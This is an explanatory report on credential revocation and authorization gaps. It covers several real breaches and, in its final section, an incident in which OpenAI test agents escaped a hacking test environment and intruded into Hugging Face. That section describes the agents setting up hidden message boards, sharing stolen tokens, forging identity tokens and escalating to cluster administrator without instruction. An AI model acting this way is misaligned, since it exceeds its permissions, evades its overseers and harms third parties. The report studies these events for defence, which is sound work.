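In continuous access evaluation, the issuer alerts the service when an event occurs that they agreed in advance should trigger a new decision, such as an administrator disabling an account. The service can then reject a token that has not expired and send the program back to the issuer. A withdrawal can therefore take effect well before the token expires, without the service having to contact the issuer at every call. The remaining delay is the time it takes to detect the event, deliver the alert and act on it.

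The issuer and the service need a common format for these alerts, especially if they belong to different organisations. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework provides one, in which alerts are signed messages called security event tokens. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile defines a set of event types for changes to sessions and credentials. ArdurAI's draft makes these alerts optional and treats them as statements of fact instead of commands. Under the draft, an alert must not change a token's status by itself, but the recipient of a relevant alert should get fresh information immediately.

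This helps only if the supplier supports the framework, and an alert can arrive late or not at all, so tokens still need to expire. If an alert is lost but the issuer itself has recorded the withdrawal, the permission keeps working for at most five minutes with five-minute tokens, but could keep working for a day with day-long ones.

### When an approval ends during a task

Even with an instant check, the situation can change between the check and the action. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. In the running example, suppose a manager approves a new run of the sales report at 9:00, and the assistant schedules the cloud job for 11:00. The manager withdraws the approval at 10:00, and the company revokes the assistant's token. The job has its own service account, so it still runs at 11:00 unless something checks the approval again or cancels the job.

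*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers on the software that carries out agents' actions and assigns only two of them mainly to this gap. Rashidi argues that some threats to the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, are the same problem under another name. In both cases, a system checks something and acts on it later, when it may have changed.

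The review also covers two flaws in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that could let it act before the user confirmed trust in a project. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a project before it works on the project's files. Versions before 1.0.111 could run code from an untrusted project before the user had answered. A separate flaw, which Anthropic fixed in version 2.0.65, could expose data, including the user's Anthropic API keys, before the user confirmed trust.

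Zhou and Zhang explain that the further an action has gone, the less revocation can prevent. Revoking access to a data source blocks future reads, but the agent may already have stored the data or included it in a summary. Once the agent has sent a request to another service, revoking the agent's credential does not cancel the request, and the receiving service may be the only one that can stop it. Revocation has no effect on information that has reached a recipient.

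Suppose an agent orders a software licence and the connection times out before the seller replies. Revoking the agent's permission prevents another attempt but does not show whether the original order went through. Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping a record of the request and treating the licence as possibly bought until the seller confirms the outcome.

Ordinary programs handle timeouts by repeating the request with the same identifier, so the seller can recognise the duplicate. An agent might instead split the order or use a different tool. The new request may not carry the old identifier, and the seller could then treat it as a separate purchase.

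An agent may also have created other credentials and tasks before losing its own access. API Evangelist (2026), a blog about the interfaces programs use to communicate, notes that a compromised session may already have produced a new API key, a scheduled export, a running workflow or even an extra administrator. Revoking the original token may not affect any of them, so an organisation has to decide in advance what "revoke this agent" covers. That decision is harder when users share a helper, because a helper that loses one user's authorization may still hold another user's valid authorization.

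One remedy is to withdraw permissions as soon as the agent finishes with them. Rashidi describes PORTICO, a system that issues time-limited permissions for each part of a task and revokes them when that part ends. Another remedy is to record which version of an approval authorized each action, as Zhou and Zhang propose, and check whether anyone has revoked that approval. In the example, the cloud account would check the approval again at 11:00, just before starting the job.

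The methods that Iskander and colleagues tested can help with multi-step tasks, but they assume that a database can undo a transaction that fails its final check. Many agent actions cannot be undone. If the assistant sends customer names to the supplier in step two, a failed check in step five comes too late. The check has to happen before each irreversible action.

### What faster revocation costs

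The number of extra requests is manageable for most companies. A thousand agents making four calls a minute would generate 12,000 renewals an hour with five-minute tokens, or 240,000 introspection requests an hour if services checked every call. The larger figure is about 67 requests a second, and Zanzibar handles more than ten million a second. The added delay is also small for an agent at this pace. If each check took 60 milliseconds, 200 calls over 50 minutes would take 12 seconds longer. The delay matters more for a search page that must check hundreds of documents before showing any results.

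Dependence on the issuer is a more serious drawback. Suppose the issuer goes offline for 20 minutes. With 60-minute tokens issued at evenly spread times, about a third of the agents would need a renewal during the outage and have to stop. With five-minute tokens, all of them would stop within five minutes. If the services check with the issuer at every call, all work that needs authorization stops immediately, including work at suppliers whose own systems are running normally.

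If the issuer is unavailable, a service could accept tokens without checking with it, but withdrawn permissions would then work again until the outage ended. Google's Zanzibar shows that a central permission system can be very reliable, but it runs on thousands of servers around the world. A smaller company may not be able to match that reliability, and its suppliers may not want their own availability to depend on the company's system.

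A company can set different rules for different actions. It could accept a five-minute delay before a withdrawal takes effect when the assistant reads routine log files, since the likely harm is small and the work can continue through a brief outage. It could require a fresh check before the assistant deletes records, creates credentials or sends customer data to a supplier, and refuse those actions if the issuer does not respond. The stricter rule would cover only a few of the assistant's calls, but the company would have to identify them in advance, and the supplier would have to support a fresh check for the ones it handles.

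## What have breaches through federation and replayed tokens shown?

Between 2020 and 2025, intruders and security researchers found all four kinds of disagreement in systems used by large organisations. Published accounts of seven cases are detailed enough to show which system accepted a credential it should have refused. Five were breaches by groups of human intruders. The other two were weaknesses in Microsoft products, with no known misuse when they became public.

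### Forged logins in the SolarWinds campaign

A cloud service trusts an assertion because of its signature, so anyone who controls the signing machine can log in as any employee. In 2020, intruders whom the US government identified as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service did this to organisations that signed their own assertions for Microsoft's cloud services. They broke into the organisations' internal networks, gained the ability to sign assertions, and issued them for employees who had not logged in.

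Microsoft's cloud accepted the assertions because their signatures were valid. It did not check them against the identity provider, as *Detecting Post-Compromise Threat Activity in Microsoft Cloud Environments*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), points out. The cloud's records therefore showed a login by an employee whom the identity provider had never authenticated.

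The campaign is named after SolarWinds, a maker of network management software. The intruders hid malicious code in a SolarWinds update that went to more than 17,000 customers. *Strengthening the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Smith, 2021), testimony to a US Senate committee by Microsoft's then president, says Microsoft had notified 60 customers that the intruders had compromised them. The intruders forged assertions in 15% of these cases, or about nine, and obtained cloud credentials by other means in the rest. The government estimated that the intruders had compromised about 100 companies and nine federal agencies in total. According to a Reuters report on NDTV, Senator Ron Wyden's staff said the intruders had used forged assertions to steal emails from dozens of US Treasury officials.

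FireEye, a security company, found the intruders in its own network and contacted Microsoft in late November 2020. By the time Microsoft blocked the malicious code, the intruders had had a way into some networks for six to nine months. Smith thought the campaign would probably still be secret if FireEye had not come forward.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) explained in its 2020 advisory, *Detecting Abuse of Authentication Mechanisms*, that federation depends on trust in the in-house components that authenticate users and sign assertions. It did not regard the forgeries as evidence of a flaw in federation's design. Wyden blamed Microsoft for failing to warn customers about a technique that researchers had published in 2017. Microsoft replied that nobody had used it in a real attack, although the NSA had already stated that attackers had been using it since at least 2017.

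The NSA is right about the protocol, but the design still made a company's cloud data only as safe as its own signing server. Microsoft also acknowledged that its programs could not detect the theft of the tools that grant cloud access.

No single update could close this gap. The agencies advised organisations to secure their identity servers and monitor how tokens are used. CISA recommended comparing the cloud's login records with the identity provider's, because a cloud login with no matching authentication may be forged. Replacing the signing key was not enough, because the intruders had also added their own credentials to existing applications in victims' cloud accounts. Removing the SolarWinds software was not enough either. CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* describes investigations at organisations that showed signs of the same abuse but had no known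 affected copy of the software.

### A consumer key that worked for business mail

Microsoft has one identity system for consumer accounts and another for organisations. Each signs tokens with its own keys, and a consumer key should work only for consumer services. In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen consumer key to forge tokens, and Exchange Online, Microsoft's mail service for organisations, accepted them. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official US inquiry, links the group to China.

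The flaw arose when Microsoft, at customers' request, created a single place to look up the current keys of both systems. Microsoft did not adequately update the code that developers used to check tokens, so some applications, including mail, did not distinguish between the two sets of keys. These applications could confirm that a Microsoft key had signed a token, but not that the key had authority over business accounts. The group could therefore use the stolen key to access essentially any Exchange Online account.

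The key, which Microsoft created in 2016, also still worked more than two years after its planned retirement in March 2021. Microsoft had delayed removing it because of difficulties in securing the consumer system. Staff replaced consumer keys by hand until 2021, when Microsoft stopped replacing them altogether after a major cloud outage linked to that process. The company had no automatic alert for old keys.

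The group got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. It had access to some of them for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. The State Department was the first to notice the intrusion, on 15 June. The next day, an alert its analysts had written produced further warnings. The alert used a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence.

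Microsoft invalidated the key later that month and cleared stored data from several other systems so they would stop accepting credentials derived from it. The group almost immediately began phishing the same mailboxes, which Microsoft took as a sign that the repair had worked. The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that other cloud providers had controls that Microsoft lacked. When the review ended, Microsoft still did not know how the group had obtained the key.

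The Board also describes an earlier token replay by the same group, after a merger like the one in Gong and Qian's opening example. Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks in 2020 and gave one of its engineers corporate credentials. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 had already compromised the engineer's computer. The group captured an authentication token and replayed it to enter Microsoft's corporate network as that engineer. The intrusion lasted from April to August 2021. It could have happened even if every individual permission was correct, because the merger brought a compromised device into Microsoft's trust domain. Microsoft suspects a connection with the 2023 intrusion but has no direct evidence.

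### One customer's token accepted at another

Entra ID is Microsoft's current identity system for organisations. Each organisation has its own tenant, a separate directory of users and permissions, and an administrator in one tenant should have no power in another. In July 2025, Mollema found that an older Microsoft interface broke this separation by accepting a token from one tenant as authority to act in another (*One Token to rule them all*, 2025).

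Microsoft's own services used these tokens to act for users when communicating with each other. The interface did not properly check which tenant a token came from, so someone with a token from their own tenant could have acted as any user, including the most powerful administrators, in almost any tenant. Mollema, a security researcher, confirmed the flaw using only test tenants and could not test the separate clouds that Microsoft runs for some governments.

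The tokens' design made the flaw more serious. They lasted 24 hours, nobody could revoke them early, and they were exempt from the access rules customers had set. A customer could not have protected itself by configuring its own tenant more carefully.

Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July, and Microsoft fixed it worldwide on 17 July. In August, Microsoft also restricted who could obtain such tokens for the old interface. It found no sign of abuse in its internal records, but this is only limited reassurance because the interface kept no record of individual requests that customers could check themselves.

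The error closely resembles the one behind the 2023 mail intrusion. In both cases, a Microsoft service accepted a token from a genuine Microsoft system without checking whether the token's issuer had authority over the account. NIST's rule that a service must take account of who issued an identifier addresses this mistake.

### One identity for two mail servers

Many organisations keep some mailboxes on their own Exchange Server and others on Exchange Online. The in-house server needs some access to the cloud service so that staff on both sides can see one another's calendar availability and profile pictures. According to Microsoft's *Exchange Server Security Changes for Hybrid Deployments* (2025), the two products shared a service principal, the identity under which a program receives permissions in Entra ID.

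This shared identity had much more authority than it needed for calendars and pictures. An intruder who had become an administrator of the in-house server could use the identity to gain significant control of the organisation's cloud mail, according to CISA's *ED 25-02*, an emergency directive to US federal agencies. The organisation had given its administrators authority over one server, but the connection extended that authority to the cloud.

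In April 2025, Microsoft introduced a remedy, a dedicated identity for the in-house server. Customers had to install an update and make the change themselves. On 6 August, Microsoft reported that very few had done so, in a post quoted in Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Tells Hybrid Exchange Customers to Get Going* (2025). CISA's *Microsoft Releases Guidance on High-Severity Vulnerability (CVE-2025-53786) in Hybrid Exchange Deployments* (2025), published the same day, relayed Microsoft's statement that it had observed no exploitation. CISA issued the directive a day later and gave agencies until the morning of 11 August to finish the work.

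Microsoft also planned short interruptions for customers that still used the shared identity, to prompt them to act. It cancelled the first one, but its *Dedicated Hybrid App* (2025) confirmed in October that a permanent block would begin at the end of that month. In a later stage, customers had until October 2026 to give the new identity narrower permissions.

Some organisations that no longer used the connection still needed to act, because the original setup had attached their certificates to the shared identity, where they stayed until somebody removed them. Microsoft provided a script to remove them, and CISA required agencies that had ever used the hybrid arrangement to clean up the old credentials.

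### Session tokens in Okta's support files

Many companies use Okta, an identity provider, to log their employees in to other services. Customers who asked Okta for technical help sometimes sent it recordings of their browser traffic. Some recordings contained session tokens, which would let anyone who presented them continue a session that a customer's employee had opened.

According to Okta's own account, *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023), an intruder had access to support files from 134 customers from 28 September to 17 October 2023 and used tokens from the files to take over the sessions of five of those customers. Okta's login service accepted each token because it was genuine and still valid, but the customer had sent it to Okta's support staff only to help solve a problem.

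The intruder entered the support system through a service account with permission to view and update support cases. An employee had saved that account's password in a personal Google account while using a work laptop. Okta thinks the password most likely leaked from that Google account or a personal device.

The password manager company 1Password reported suspicious activity on 29 September. Okta suspected malware or phishing at the company and met 1Password's staff four times over the next few days. BeyondTrust, another security company, reported suspicious activity on 2 October. Okta's investigators missed the downloads for 14 days because they were searching for one kind of log entry and the downloads had produced another. On 13 October, BeyondTrust supplied an internet address that the intruder had used, which led Okta to the service account. The intruder had access for 19 days, 18 of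 them after 1Password's report.

Okta disabled the service account and revoked the tokens in the stolen files. It also blocked personal Google profiles in Chrome on work laptops and added monitoring to the support system. It introduced an option that makes administrators log in again when their network changes. This is a limited form of binding a token to its sender, and it covers only administrators.

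### Credentials that Cloudflare thought were unused

The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare was one of the five customers. Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues report in *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* that the company discovered the intrusion on 18 October 2023 and contained it. Cloudflare then had to replace every credential that had leaked through Okta.

Cloudflare failed to replace four of the thousands of credentials exposed in the October 2023 Okta breach, and an attacker used them to enter its systems. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas explain in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that staff wrongly believed the four credentials, one token and three service accounts, were unused. The three that mattered most gave access to Cloudflare's Atlassian systems.

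- A token for Moveworks, an outside service, gave remote access to Cloudflare's Atlassian systems, which included its internal wiki and bug database.
- An account for the online application Smartsheet had administrative access to the bug database.
- A third account gave access to Cloudflare's source code.

The fourth credential led to a separate cloud environment with no customer data. Cloudflare's systems accepted all four credentials because nobody had revoked them. The suppliers' software had worked correctly, and Prince and colleagues say the suppliers were not at fault.

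An intruder began trying the credentials on 14 November and reached the wiki and bug database the next day. On 23 November, the intruder added the Smartsheet account to an administrator group. This set off an automatic alert within two minutes, and Cloudflare disabled the account 35 minutes after the alert. That was 36 days after Cloudflare discovered the original theft. A five-minute token would have expired long before the intruder tried it, but service accounts often use credentials that work until somebody changes them.

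A week before Cloudflare disabled the Smartsheet account, the intruder had used it to create a second account that looked like an ordinary employee's, so disabling the first did not end the intrusion. Cloudflare found and disabled the second account 48 minutes after the first, and ended the intruder's remaining access the next day. API Evangelist warned about this kind of leftover access.

Other controls limited the damage. The intruder tried to enter Cloudflare's Okta account, its customer dashboard and a data centre that was not yet in use, and failed each time. The intruder viewed 120 of 11,904 code repositories. Cloudflare still could not be sure it had found everything, so it replaced more than 5,000 credentials and examined 4,893 systems. This work was the company's highest priority for more than a month.

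### Tokens in a supplier's keeping

Drift is an AI chat agent from Salesloft, a sales software company. Customers connected it to Salesforce, where businesses keep customer records, and Drift held OAuth tokens for that access. In August 2025, intruders obtained these tokens and presented them to Salesforce, which accepted them. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that the activity began by 8 August and continued until at least 18 August, and that the intruders exported large volumes of data.

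Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that the thefts might have affected. The intruders also targeted tokens that connected Drift to other services, including email. Google then advised customers to treat all tokens for those connections as compromised, according to Decipher's *UNC6395 Expands Data Theft Campaign to Email OAuth Tokens* (2025).

*Google warns UNC6395 stole data via Salesforce integrations* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that the stolen data included passwords and credentials for Amazon's cloud and for Snowflake, a data storage service. If a customer revoked only Drift's token, the intruders could therefore still have had other working credentials. Salesforce and Salesloft revoked Drift's access, and Salesforce removed Drift from its marketplace.

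The Hacker News reports that the intruders took refresh tokens too, so short lifetimes for the access tokens would have given much less protection.

Gong and Qian's result about checking each partner separately concerns permissions, so it does not protect those partners from an intruder who obtains the central company's credentials. Drift was connected to hundreds of companies that may have had no other links to each other, and one set of thefts put all of them at risk.

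The reports attribute the thefts to the intruders and do not describe Drift itself exceeding its permissions. The thefts give some idea of how much access companies had granted a chat agent, since its tokens were enough to export large amounts of customer data.

### The seven cases compared

| Disagreement | Case | What the receiving system wrongly accepted | How long | Known extent | Who noticed or gave warning | Main repair |
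|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who the principal is | SolarWinds campaign, 2020 | Assertions that intruders had signed as a customer's identity provider | No figure for the forgeries; six to nine months of access to some networks | About 9 of the 60 customers Microsoft notified | FireEye, a victim | Secure identity servers; compare login records |
| Who the principal is | Storm-0558, 2023 | Tokens for business mail signed with a consumer key | At least six weeks | 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts | US State Department, a victim | Invalidate the key; clear stored credentials |
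| Who the principal is | Entra ID flaw, 2025 | A token from another organisation's tenant | Unknown before the report; three days after it | No known victims | An outside researcher | Correct the check; restrict the tokens |
| What a role means | Hybrid Exchange, 2025 | An in-house server's use of the cloud service's own identity | More than six months from the first remedy to the permanent block | No known victims at the time of the warning | Microsoft and CISA | A separate identity for the server |
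| Whether a permission is still valid | Cloudflare, 2023 | Four credentials that should have been replaced | 36 days from discovery of the theft to the alert | One company | Cloudflare's automatic alert | Replace more than 5,000 credentials |
| Who may hold the credential | Okta, 2023 | Session tokens from customers' support files | 19 days of access to the files | Files from 134 customers; sessions of 5 | 1Password, a customer | Revoke the tokens; new logins after a network change |
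| Who may hold the credential | Salesloft Drift, 2025 | Tokens meant for Drift | At least 10 days | More than 700 organisations possibly affected | Google's researchers | Revoke Drift's access |

Some cases fit more than one category. Storm-0558's key was years past its planned retirement, and an attacker held the credentials at Cloudflare, which were also overdue for replacement. The shared Exchange identity also involved a disagreement about who the principal was, because two programs used it. The table lists each case under the disagreement that best explains why the receiving system granted access.

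In the SolarWinds, Storm-0558 and Okta cases, a customer or victim noticed the problem before the company whose service had accepted the credentials did. This fits the expectation that mismatches between systems last longer when they allow too much access than when they allow too little.

How quickly the flaws were fixed depended heavily on who had to act. Microsoft closed the Entra ID flaw in three days because it could change its own service for every customer at once. The Exchange repair took months because each organisation had to change its own server. A gap between a company and its supplier is likely to resemble the Exchange case, since neither side can change both systems.

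The two failures to check a token's issuer are the clearest sign that these gaps recur. Mollema found the Entra ID flaw more than a year after the Cyber Safety Review Board published its criticism of Microsoft, which has far more security staff than most of its customers.

### Breaches that nobody reports

The seven cases cannot show how common authorization gaps are, because an incident becomes public only if somebody detects and discloses it. Nobody has published a count of connected systems to compare the cases with, or a count of gaps that administrators found and closed before anyone used them.

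Smith warned the Senate committee in 2021 that concentrating on the known SolarWinds victims would create a selection bias. Microsoft could see the intruders only when they moved from a victim's own network into Microsoft's cloud, so its 60 customers did not include victims whose intruders stayed inside or used another company's cloud. The 15% figure for forged assertions has the same limitation.

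Detection also depends on which records an organisation keeps. CISA noted that standard Microsoft licences kept audit records for 90 days, and that upgrading did not recover older ones. After Storm-0558, the US Commerce Department could not examine past access to its mail because it had not paid for the detailed log. Microsoft first told the department that the group had entered on 21 June, but records later showed access on 6 June. The intrusion as a whole may also have begun before the start date Microsoft published, which it based on records normally kept for 30 days.

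Even a thorough investigation may not confirm that an intruder is gone. In 2022, the US Government Accountability Office warned that the SolarWinds intruders might still have undiscovered access to agencies and companies, according to SC Magazine.

The Cyber Safety Review Board observed that cloud providers do not always publish a flaw if they can fix it without any action by customers. Microsoft published a notice about the Entra ID flaw seven weeks after fixing it. SecurityWeek argued that the notice's brief assurance that customers need do nothing disguised how serious the threat was. Most of the public detail about the flaw comes from Mollema. If Microsoft had found the flaw in an internal review, outsiders might have learned little or nothing about it.

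The first official account can be wrong as well. Okta initially reported that the breach had affected less than 1% of its customers, but in late November 2023 it said that the intruder had also taken the names and email addresses of nearly all its customer support users, according to Krebs on Security (2023). In September 2023, Microsoft published what it considered the most probable explanation for the theft of the consumer key. It soon realised that it had no evidence for an important part of that explanation, but did not correct it publicly until March 2024.

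Microsoft's identity systems feature in four of the seven cases. This may reflect weaknesses in its products, but Microsoft also has a very large number of customers and has faced unusually close official scrutiny, so the cases do not show that other providers are safer.

These breaches are an even weaker guide to how an AI agent would fare. The intruders first had to obtain credentials, and they were looking for valuable information. An agent already has credentials and usually has an assigned task, so it might never encounter an authorization gap, or it might cross one without stealing anything. Detection could also work differently. The State Department's analysts caught Storm-0558 partly by comparing each application's access to mailboxes with its normal pattern, and an agent that chooses new steps for every task may have no normal pattern.

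## Have AI agents crossed these gaps on their own?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this. During much of the escape and break-in, they used credentials that belonged to other people or programs, and systems at several companies accepted those credentials. Both companies and several outside investigators have published accounts, which show in unusual detail how agents can cross authorization gaps on their own.

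### The test and the intrusion

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which each agent has to exploit a weakness in software and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model that it had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers, played a smaller part. Both models ran without the safeguards OpenAI applies to its products, because the company wanted to measure everything they could do.

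OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without open access to the internet. The agents left the test environment by exploiting previously unknown flaws in a service that supplied their software packages.

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to a company summary quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Most of the actions failed, Fortune (2026) reports. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an assessment by three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI.

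The agents reached five customer datasets, whose names and files suggest a connection with ExploitGym or a related test called CyberGym. Hugging Face found no effect on other customers' models, datasets or packages. The agents also downloaded four of the company's private code repositories and obtained credentials for its cloud accounts, private network and messaging system.

### One credential shared by many agents

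The permission problems began about two months earlier, inside OpenAI. The test environment's rules kept agents apart, but the package service had no such rule. OpenAI had given many research workloads the same credential for the service, and that credential let them upload files as well as download packages.

On 12 May, during a training run, an agent needed a file it could not reach. It left a note in the package service asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. The next day, other agents began finding such notes and writing their own, and the service gradually became a message board. OpenAI states that the agents did this with the shared credential and without exploiting a flaw. This was an authorization gap even before any break-in, because one system was supposed to prevent communication between agents and a connected system allowed it.

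In late June, agents exploited a flaw in the package service to gain administrator access with the shared credential. A security alert on 27 June led OpenAI's staff to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. Heavy use by the agents made the service fail on 4 July. The next day, OpenAI took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. The company removed the shared credential from new workloads, rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July.

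The agents had a new message board by 8 July. METR explains that they no longer needed the shared credential, because the minimal permissions for installing packages were enough to leave messages. METR believes the package service was never designed to keep its users' activity separate. OpenAI had withdrawn a credential and fixed a flaw, but the package service still let agents communicate when the other system did not.

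An agent that found a credential could now use the new board to share it with all the others. About 1,200 agents used the board, and by 13 July they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on it.

### Users' tokens that still worked

On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset. All 14 were still valid and allowed the holder to publish on Hugging Face as the user. The agent posted them on the message board.

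This was the simplest form of token replay. If the tokens had expired after an hour, as Jones and Hardt advise, they might have been useless by the time an agent found them.

Agents had used exposed Hugging Face tokens before the July intrusion. One did so on 13 May to look for a missing file, and on 26 May others used six such tokens, some of them to create a repository. OpenAI has found no evidence that the 26 May activity was connected with the intrusion.

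The agents also used systems belonging to customers of two other companies. By 9 July, they had an exposed credential for an account at a storage company that OpenAI does not name. They used that account until 13 July to store results and further credentials. They also took control of an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left accessible without a login, and ran much of the intrusion from there. OpenAI found no wider effect on the storage company, and Modal says its own platform was not compromised.

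### From one worker to several clusters

On 11 July, the agents used flaws in Hugging Face's dataset processing to run commands on a worker, a program that prepares datasets for display. They eventually ran commands on 41 workers. The workers were in one of Hugging Face's several connected clusters, which are groups of computers that administrators manage as one system.

Most of the agent's later progress came from credentials. Hugging Face's detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), describes the intrusion. Two later analyses, noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) and trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, explain the permissions involved.

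The agents first acted under the identity of the computer a worker was running on. The cluster let that identity obtain credentials for other services, including one that managed storage. The storage service's tokens lasted 24 hours and allowed it to start new programs anywhere in the cluster, a broader permission than managing storage would seem to require. The agents used this permission to gain full control of one of the cluster's computers, and then of others.

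They then read a credential for a connector, a program that gave access to Hugging Face's clusters. Several clusters accepted the same credential, and a setup mistake had given the connector's account full administrator rights. According to trackr.live, citing Hugging Face, the agents became administrators of two clusters within one second. This step did not require a flaw in the clusters' software, because the credential was genuine and each cluster applied the permissions assigned to it.

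Another credential was a key for signing identity tokens. The agents used it to issue their own tokens, and an internal storage service accepted one as authority to download a private CyberGym file from a user's account. The SolarWinds intruders had exploited the same kind of trust in signed tokens.

The agents also obtained a key to Hugging Face's private network. The network accepted a connection from a machine at Modal because the machine had a valid key. Controls on the code repositories relied on the network to keep outsiders away, so the agents could now get past those controls.

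OpenAI says it took under 13 hours to get from the first command on a single worker to administrative access across several clusters. The first command ran at 16:07 UTC on 11 July. noze's summary of Hugging Face's timeline puts the use of the connector credential at 22:43, less than seven hours later. OpenAI dates that step to around midnight and says the access was read-only at first. The accounts agree on the sequence and its speed, which matter for revocation because a 24-hour token issued at the start would still have been valid at the end. Shorter-lived tokens would have helped less than usual, because agents in control of a computer in the cluster could keep requesting new ones.

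### Where narrower permissions held

One agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, obtained temporary credentials for the computer its worker was running on. The cluster accepted them and let the agent read information about that computer and the worker, but denied its attempts to list resources more widely and to read the cluster's stored secrets.

This is direct evidence that a narrow permission can stop an agent that already has a valid credential and is trying to go further. But other agents that started from the same kind of identity got around this limit by obtaining the storage service's credentials, which carried much broader rights. As in Gong and Qian's model, a ban on direct access left an indirect route open. The restriction on the computer's identity was sound, but it could protect the secrets only if every identity an agent could obtain from it was equally restricted.

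The agents met two more limits when they used a stolen key to change a private code repository and propose a change to the company's code. According to trackr.live, a policy enforced when the build system ran prevented malicious changes to the build scripts. Unlike the clusters, the build system checked the action itself instead of trusting a request because it came from a recognised program. Nobody merged or released the proposed code change.

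The other limit was at OpenAI. On 9 July, the rebuilt package service issued year-long tokens to agents that had not logged in. The agents later tried and failed to use them to get administrator rights. The tokens' narrow scope prevented the worst outcome despite their long lifetime. At Hugging Face, the storage service's tokens lasted only a day but allowed far more damage because of what they permitted.

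### How long the credentials worked

| Credential | What accepted it | How long the agents used it | What closed the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared credential for packages | OpenAI's package service | About eight weeks, from 12 May to 5 July | OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials and stopped giving new workloads the shared one |
| A customer's storage account | A storage company | 9 to 13 July | OpenAI began removing the public files after its alert on 19 July |
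| 14 users' tokens | Hugging Face | From 10 July | Hugging Face revoked exposed keys in July |
| Service credentials and keys | Hugging Face's clusters, private network and code repositories | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face cut off network access, then revoked and replaced the credentials |
| Signing key for administrator tokens | OpenAI's package service | 13 to 19 July | OpenAI deleted 22 administrator accounts and removed the service from the research environment |

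Hugging Face acted first. Its security tools had connected the warning signs during the intrusion but had not rated them urgent enough to call the staff on duty, as relayed by trackr.live. Once staff responded, they ended the agents' access, rebuilt the affected machines and began replacing other credentials as a precaution. The company announced the intrusion on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), before it knew whose agents were responsible.

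OpenAI did not know either. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity in its own systems led OpenAI to start a separate investigation. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two because of the intrusion. As in several of the breaches by human intruders, the victim noticed before the organisation where the problem started.

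The last row of the table shows that a credential can remain usable after the attack that exposed it. Agents had copied the package service's signing key on 13 July. Six days later, agents using a different unreleased model found the copy and a way to use it, and the service accepted them as administrators. Agents then gained administrator rights over an OpenAI research cluster, and on the same day they read 956 secrets from the company's cloud credential store. This incident was separate from the attack on Hugging Face, but it triggered the alert that uncovered OpenAI's role in that attack.

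Revocation worked better for the keys that had spread across the internet, because revoking a key disables every copy, including those that haven't been found. In September, researchers found fragments of the agents' programs, including Hugging Face keys, on public web pages. The pages had been open to anyone for more than two months, according to Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*. Hugging Face had not known about these pages, but it confirmed that it had revoked all the keys in July.

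### Was the cause flawed software or authorization?

Some security specialists see nothing new in the case. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls it a major failure of operational security rather than a result about AI capability. OpenAI isolated its agents but gave them all access to a shared service connected to the network, which Horatau considers a classic mistake. A narrower objection is that the agents succeeded because of flawed software, so the case has little to do with authorization.

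Sorting the documented steps by the main reason each one succeeded helps to test that claim.

| Step | Main type of failure | Why it succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Building the first message board | Over-wide grant | The shared credential let agents write where other agents could read |
| Leaving the test environment | Software flaw | The package service had unknown flaws |
| Using an account at the storage company | Exposed credential | A customer's credential was public and still valid |
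| Taking over an application at Modal | Software flaw | The application was open to anyone and could be made to run their commands |
| Publishing as Hugging Face users | Exposed credential | 14 tokens were public and still valid |
| Running commands on Hugging Face's workers | Software flaw | The dataset processing had unknown flaws |
| Starting programs elsewhere in the cluster | Over-wide grant | The storage service had more permissions than its job seems to need |
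| Becoming administrator of connected clusters | Over-wide grant | A setup mistake made the connector an administrator |
| Downloading a private file with a forged token | Trust between systems | The storage service trusted any token signed with the right key |
| Getting past controls on code repositories | Trust between systems | The controls trusted the private network, which trusted a key |

Three of the ten steps depended mainly on software flaws, two on exposed credentials, three on overly broad permissions and two on trust between systems. The totals depend on how the steps are divided, and some steps fit more than one type. The connector, for example, also involved trust between systems, because several clusters accepted the same credential. An exposed credential is not always an authorization failure, since the user who published it may be at fault.

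The order of the steps partly supports the objection. Without the flaws in the package service and the dataset processing, the agents could not have left the test environment as they did in July or run commands at Hugging Face. The overly broad grants at Hugging Face would not have mattered in this case, because no agent could have used them.

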